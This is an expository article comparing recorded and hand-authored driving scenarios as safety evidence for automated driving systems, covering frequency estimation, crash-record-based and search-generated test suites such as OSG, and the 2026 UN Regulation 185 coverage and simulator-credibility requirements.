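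A harvested scenario with modelled traffic is only partly recorded. The road and starting positions may come from the log, while the movements that decide the outcome come from a model. Bergamini and colleagues' simulated road users were on average 2.99 metres from their real positions after five seconds, even when the ego vehicle followed its recorded path exactly. The scenario file should therefore label the traffic as well as the map, showing which road users follow the log, which follow a model, and when the model takes over.

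## Which source gives better evidence of safety?

A developer who claims that an ADS is safe enough for public roads has to establish how often the system will meet each kind of situation, whether it copes with known hazards, and how many hazards nobody has thought of yet. Recordings are better evidence of frequency, while scenarios written by hand are better for testing known hazards. Neither is strong evidence about unknown hazards, although a recording can contain an event that nobody expected.

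The SOTIF (Safety of the Intended Functionality) standard covers dangers that arise even when every component works as designed. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. One aim of testing is to shrink the group that is both hazardous and unknown.

| Question | Harvested scenarios | Authored scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a situation occur? | A count, for the places and times in which the fleet drove | No answer without outside data |
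| Does the system handle known hazards? | Few dangerous examples, with real details | As many examples as the author wants, each with a stated purpose |
| Which hazards remain unknown? | Occasional surprises | Whatever more experts or a search algorithm can add |

### How often does a situation occur?

Suppose a parked van hides the oncoming traffic in 1 of every 200 left turns at a city's T-junctions, and 1 oncoming driver in 50 is well over the speed limit. If the two are independent, they coincide in 1 turn in 10,000. The chance that a recording of n turns contains at least one event with probability p is:

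$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Left turns recorded | Expected with a van | Expected with a fast driver | Expected with both | Chance of at least one with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 150 | 600 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 100 | Over 99.9% |

Ten thousand turns are enough for a fair estimate of how common the vans and the fast drivers each are, but there is a 37% chance that the combination never appears. Estimating the combination's frequency to within 20% takes about 96 examples, the same number as for deaths in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Collecting that many would take about 960,000 recorded turns.

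Multiplying the two separate frequencies may overestimate or underestimate how often the two occur together. Drivers may slow down beside a parked van, which would make the combination rarer. Or vans may deliver early in the morning, when the road is empty and people drive faster, which would make it more common.

The frequencies also depend on where the fleet drove. Suppose the van blocks the view in 0.25% of turns in the suburbs and 1.5% in the centre, and the fleet made 80% of its turns in the suburbs. The average is then 0.5%, the 1 in 200 used above. If the finished service makes half its turns in the centre, the correct figure is 0.875%, or 1 in 114. An analyst can make this correction only for districts where the fleet drove. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reports that *Safety First for Automated Driving*, an industry white paper, identifies representativeness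 as a challenge for statistical safety arguments.

A hand-written suite does not record how often its scenarios occur in traffic, so its pass rate is not an estimate of how often the vehicle would succeed on the road, though it is easy to mistake for one. Suppose the ego vehicle fails only when the oncoming car drives at 70 km/h, and always fails then. It would fail 45 of the 405 concrete scenarios for the T-junction, or 11%, because the grid has the same number of tests for each of its nine speeds. If only 1% of real drivers go that fast, the failure rate in such encounters would be nearer 1%.

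DGITM (2023), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, acknowledges that its method of selecting a limited number of scenarios regardless of probability seems to contradict a safety argument that weights events by frequency and severity. It answers that the selected scenarios are used to check whether the system responds safely, and that this does not call the frequency-based work into question. That seems right, as long as nobody converts the share of passed tests into a probability of driving safely.

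### Does the system handle known hazards?

An engineer can write a scenario by hand to test a written requirement, such as "wait if the view of oncoming traffic is blocked", so a failure shows which requirement the ADS broke. The engineer can also make the scenario gradually harder to find the point at which the ADS fails. A recording contains at most one version of a dangerous event, and the recorded traffic will not respond if the ADS drives differently from the recorded vehicle.

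Defenders of recordings can reply that whoever writes a scenario chooses its details as well as its hazard, and may choose badly. Real vans may park right on the corner rather than 2 to 10 metres past it. A recorded near miss might include a cyclist squeezing between the van and the kerb, which few writers would think to add.

Authored and generated tests can also be too hard to be useful. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* describes a car that swerves out of the ego vehicle's blind spot and hits it before any system could react. A crash in that test reveals little about the driving system. In a milder test, a car drifted slightly over the lane line and almost stopped, and Interfuser, a learned driving system, exposed a real weakness by hitting it when the crash was avoidable.

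### Tests built from crash records

Crash reports describe events that are both real and dangerous, so they avoid some of the problems of ordinary recordings and invented hazards. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) uses them to address weaknesses of fixed, hand-designed test suites. Experts at bodies such as Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, choose test templates and vary a few numbers in each. They have to revise the templates as sensors and driving software improve. Every car also gets the same tests, so the tests may miss a fault that only one system has.

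In one scenario template, the car in front brakes while the tested car follows. The template varies the speeds of the two cars but leaves out roadworks, which Parashar and Fan say make a failure substantially more likely.

The study began with 2,295 NHTSA records of crashes involving an ADS. Removing those with a redacted description left 1,911. Of these, the study kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning left or right, since its simulator could reproduce these movements easily.

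Software sorted the 235 crashes into 20 groups, and a language model, GPT-5.2, wrote one test for each group. It first rewrote a crash description to suit the simulator, then chose values such as speeds and starting gaps. After a trial run, it adjusted these values using a measurement such as the smallest gap between the vehicles. This adjustment makes the tests specific to one system, because values that bring one ADS close to a crash may be harmless to another. The 20 scenarios revealed some failures in the tested system, a simple car-following model.

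The filtering removed 90% of the original crashes, including those with a reversing vehicle, so these tests still have gaps, many of them caused by the simulator's limits. The language model also replaced some unsuitable crashes with plausible alternatives, so a test may be only loosely related to a real event.

The suite also does not reflect how common each danger is. Of the 235 crashes, 214 happened at intersections and one at a traffic circle, yet at least one of the 20 tests takes place at a traffic circle. Including such a rare setting is sensible for finding different faults. But even the original counts could not provide a crash rate, because crash records leave out the times an ADS handled the same situation without crashing.

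### Which hazards remain unknown?

A recording can contain something that nobody planned to look for, which is the best argument for continuing to collect data after the common situations are familiar. Recordings also allow a rough estimate of what is still missing. If N₁ is the number of kinds of situation that appear exactly once among n recorded events, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is:

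$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

If analysts sort 10,000 recorded left turns and find 12 kinds that occurred only once, about 0.12% of further turns should be of a kind they have not seen. A fleet that makes 10,000 left turns a day would at first meet about 12 such turns daily.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind of situation. If each van position counts as a new kind, nearly every turn will be new. The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, and it doesn't show how many of the new situations will be dangerous.

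The usual objection to hand-written suites is that they are limited by what their writers can imagine. Work in France provides some evidence for this. Administrations and technical organisations there collaborated on lists of functional scenarios, and DGITM (2025) reports that the participants' scenarios went beyond the existing lists. The earlier writers had therefore missed some scenarios, but other people could find some of them without new recordings.

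DGITM also recommends working through combinations in a set order. For a conflict between two vehicles, the experts start with the characteristics of both and then adapt the encounter to different surroundings. For a complicated scene that calls for caution, they describe the scene first and then add the vehicle's manoeuvre. This helps them think of combinations they would otherwise miss, but a factor that nobody listed still cannot appear in any combination.

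Comparing hazard lists from two independent teams can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. If one team lists 50 hazards, the other lists 40 and they have 20 in common, a standard estimate of the total is 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. The teams have found 70 different hazards between them, so about 30 would be missing. The real number missing is probably higher, because experts with similar training tend to list and overlook the same hazards.

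### Has anyone compared the two directly?

There appears to be no published study that runs one ADS through a harvested suite and an authored suite for the same ODD, then compares the faults that each one finds. The closest evidence comes from *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, whose framework, OSG, combines expert knowledge with recordings and can make scenarios more natural or more dangerous. It works as follows:

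1. The researchers pick six situations from NHTSA's list of what happens just before crashes. They take the ones with the highest economic losses that involve at least two vehicles, including a left turn across traffic at a junction without lights.
2. They write each situation as a logical scenario.
3. Software finds matching situations in public recordings of motorways, junctions and roundabouts.
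4. A statistical model learns which combinations of values are common in those recordings, and uses this to score how natural a new scenario is.
5. A search algorithm looks for concrete scenarios with the desired balance of naturalness and danger. It keeps groups of dissimilar scenarios so that the suite does not fill up with copies of one failure.
6. A simulator runs each candidate, and the result guides the next round of the search.

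The search tries to maximise this quantity:

$$G = \left(A^{\omega^2} + N^{(1-\omega)^2}\right)^{e^{\omega(1-\omega)}}$$

A measures danger from the number of collisions and the shortest time to collision, and N measures naturalness. Both range from 0 to 1. The tester sets ω. At ω = 0, the exponent of A is zero, so that term is constant and only naturalness affects the search. At ω = 1, only danger affects it.

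The researchers generated 5,000 tests of each situation for Apollo, Baidu's driving system, across five settings of ω, and repeated the process ten times. They sorted the collisions into 18 types by the other car's position and whether it was much faster, much slower or about as fast as the ego vehicle. A separate experiment measured how often Apollo and other systems crashed. The table includes Highway Agent, a simple rule-based driver.

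| ω | Types of collision, Apollo | Crash rate, Apollo | Crash rate in left turns, Apollo | Crash rate, Highway Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most natural) | 15 | 4.0% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 20.9% | 35.4% | 17.5% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 25.5% | 39.9% | 20.9% |
| 0.7 | 13 | 32.8% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| 1 (most dangerous) | 15 | 37.9% | 46.2% | 29.8% |

Tests at the five settings found 17 types in total, 11 of which appeared at every setting. The most natural and the most dangerous tests each found two types that the other missed. For example, a collision with a much slower car that cut off the ego vehicle occurred at ω = 1 but not at ω = 0. This supports using both kinds of test.

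The evidence for the intermediate settings is weaker, because every type that appeared at them also appeared at one of the two extremes. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. One type appeared at 0, 0.5 and 0.7 but not at 0.3 or 1, which is hard to explain by the level of risk. The paper lists which types appeared but not how many times.

The researchers also use OSG to rank driving systems. On the natural tests alone, Highway Agent scored 86.21 out of 100 and Apollo 84.35. With all five settings, Apollo scored 85.06 and Highway Agent 61.65. They conclude that natural scenarios alone can be misleading, because a simple system may do well in easy traffic but badly in difficult traffic.

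The crash rates in the same paper do not fit that account. Highway Agent crashed more often than Apollo in the natural tests and less often at every other setting. Apollo's score hardly differs between the two rankings, although Apollo crashed about six times as often at ω = 0.5 as at ω = 0. The score also counts near misses, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The search also built different scenarios for each system, and Highway Agent ran in a different simulator.

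The choice of weights matters too. The combined score gives each setting this weight:

$$K(\omega) = e^{-\frac{(\omega-0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.1^2}}$$

The tests at ω = 0.5 therefore make up about 79% of the score, and those at 0.3 and 0.7 make up nearly all the rest. The most natural and most dangerous tests count for a few millionths each. The researchers chose these weights because they consider balanced scenarios the most informative, not because of how often anything happens on the road. Reporting the result at each setting, as the paper suggests, would be more useful than relying on one number.

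None of this evidence directly compares recorded scenarios with handwritten ones. Even the most natural OSG tests are generated, and they cover only situations that experts had already linked to costly crashes, so Apollo's 4% crash rate in these tests is not an estimate of its crash rate in traffic.

### Using both sources in one estimate

Recordings and authored tests can each supply a different number in the same calculation. Let eᵢ be the share of left turns in which hazard i occurs, and qᵢ the probability that the ADS fails when it does. The total probability of failure in a left turn is then roughly:

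$$R = \sum_i e_i q_i + e_u q_u$$

The sum covers the hazards on the developer's list, and the last term covers the unlisted ones. Recordings are the natural source for each eᵢ. Authored or generated tests can provide qᵢ if their speeds and distances occur with realistic frequencies.

If the van and the fast driver coincide in 1 turn in 10,000, and the ADS fails in 2% of suitably weighted tests, this hazard should cause two failures per million left turns. If the frequency comes from only three examples in 30,000 recorded turns, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 5.8 failures per million. Running another thousand simulations would not narrow that range much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of recorded examples. Neither source supplies a good value for the last term, which covers unlisted hazards, so a developer who leaves it out is assuming that the list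 is complete.

### What the UN rules of 2026 require

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One set, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries that have signed a separate agreement, including the United States. Each of those countries is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

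The requirement most directly relevant to scenarios is paragraph 7.3.2.16(a) of Regulation 185, quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. In its safety case, the manufacturer must explain how it selected scenarios to give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and must give the method, metrics and targets behind that judgement. Foretellix concludes that a large number of simulations is not enough by itself. The company sells testing software and so has an interest in that reading, but the quoted words support it.

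Under paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, the assessor then checks whether simulation, track tests and road tests together provide enough coverage to support the safety case. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on how to judge this coverage, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The guidance lists the operating environment, the system's driving abilities, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. According to a footnote, no single item on this list is enough to document coverage.

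At the T-junction, a manufacturer might therefore have to show that its tests include bends and parked vehicles, that the ego vehicle can give way, that the scenarios include left turns across traffic, and that the system obeys the priority rules. A test suite could cover some of these well and others badly. For instance, thousands of recorded left turns at crossroads with traffic lights would cover the manoeuvre but not the view blocked by a bend or parked vehicles.

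These provisions favour neither recorded nor hand-written scenarios, and they do not specify how abstract a scenario should be. This fits the rules' general approach. Japan's representative told the UN vehicle forum in March that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The draft global regulation also set no quantitative performance requirements, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

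The coverage requirement probably leads manufacturers to use both sources. A fleet seldom drives at the boundaries of its ODD, so recordings contain few examples from there and somebody has to write or generate the rest. Regulators also audit whether the manufacturer's scenario analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A recording is good evidence that a condition is foreseeable, because the condition has already happened.

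The rules also require manufacturers to show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, earlier UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the conditions compared. For example, a developer who had compared the two only on dry, straight roads would need to justify using the simulator for a wet bend.

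In November 2026 the trade site Highways News reported on ISO/PAS 34506, a new international standard for judging simulators, in *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. An assessment under the standard covers how well the simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the result as part of their evidence for Regulation 185, but the standard does not replace the regulation's requirements.

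According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), several existing approaches rely largely on what suppliers report about their own models, with few ways to check it independently. A shared method could help with this problem. The paper also describes the European Union's credibility rules as too general and qualitative to be scientifically rigorous.

As Highways News describes them, all three parts of the ISO assessment concern the simulation environment, not the source of the scenarios. A simulator could reproduce braking and sensor behaviour accurately but still use the wrong speed limit at a T-junction. A manufacturer therefore needs separate evidence that the road, the van and the oncoming driver are realistic.

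Regulators rely on monitoring after release to find hazards that remain unknown at approval. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines the European Union's 2022 rules and concludes that their approval process never resolves the uncertainties, so the public takes part in a continuing experiment. The UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in traffic and report on their performance. When that monitoring reveals a new hazard, engineers can turn the recording into a test for the next software version, but by then at least one vehicle has met the hazard on the road.
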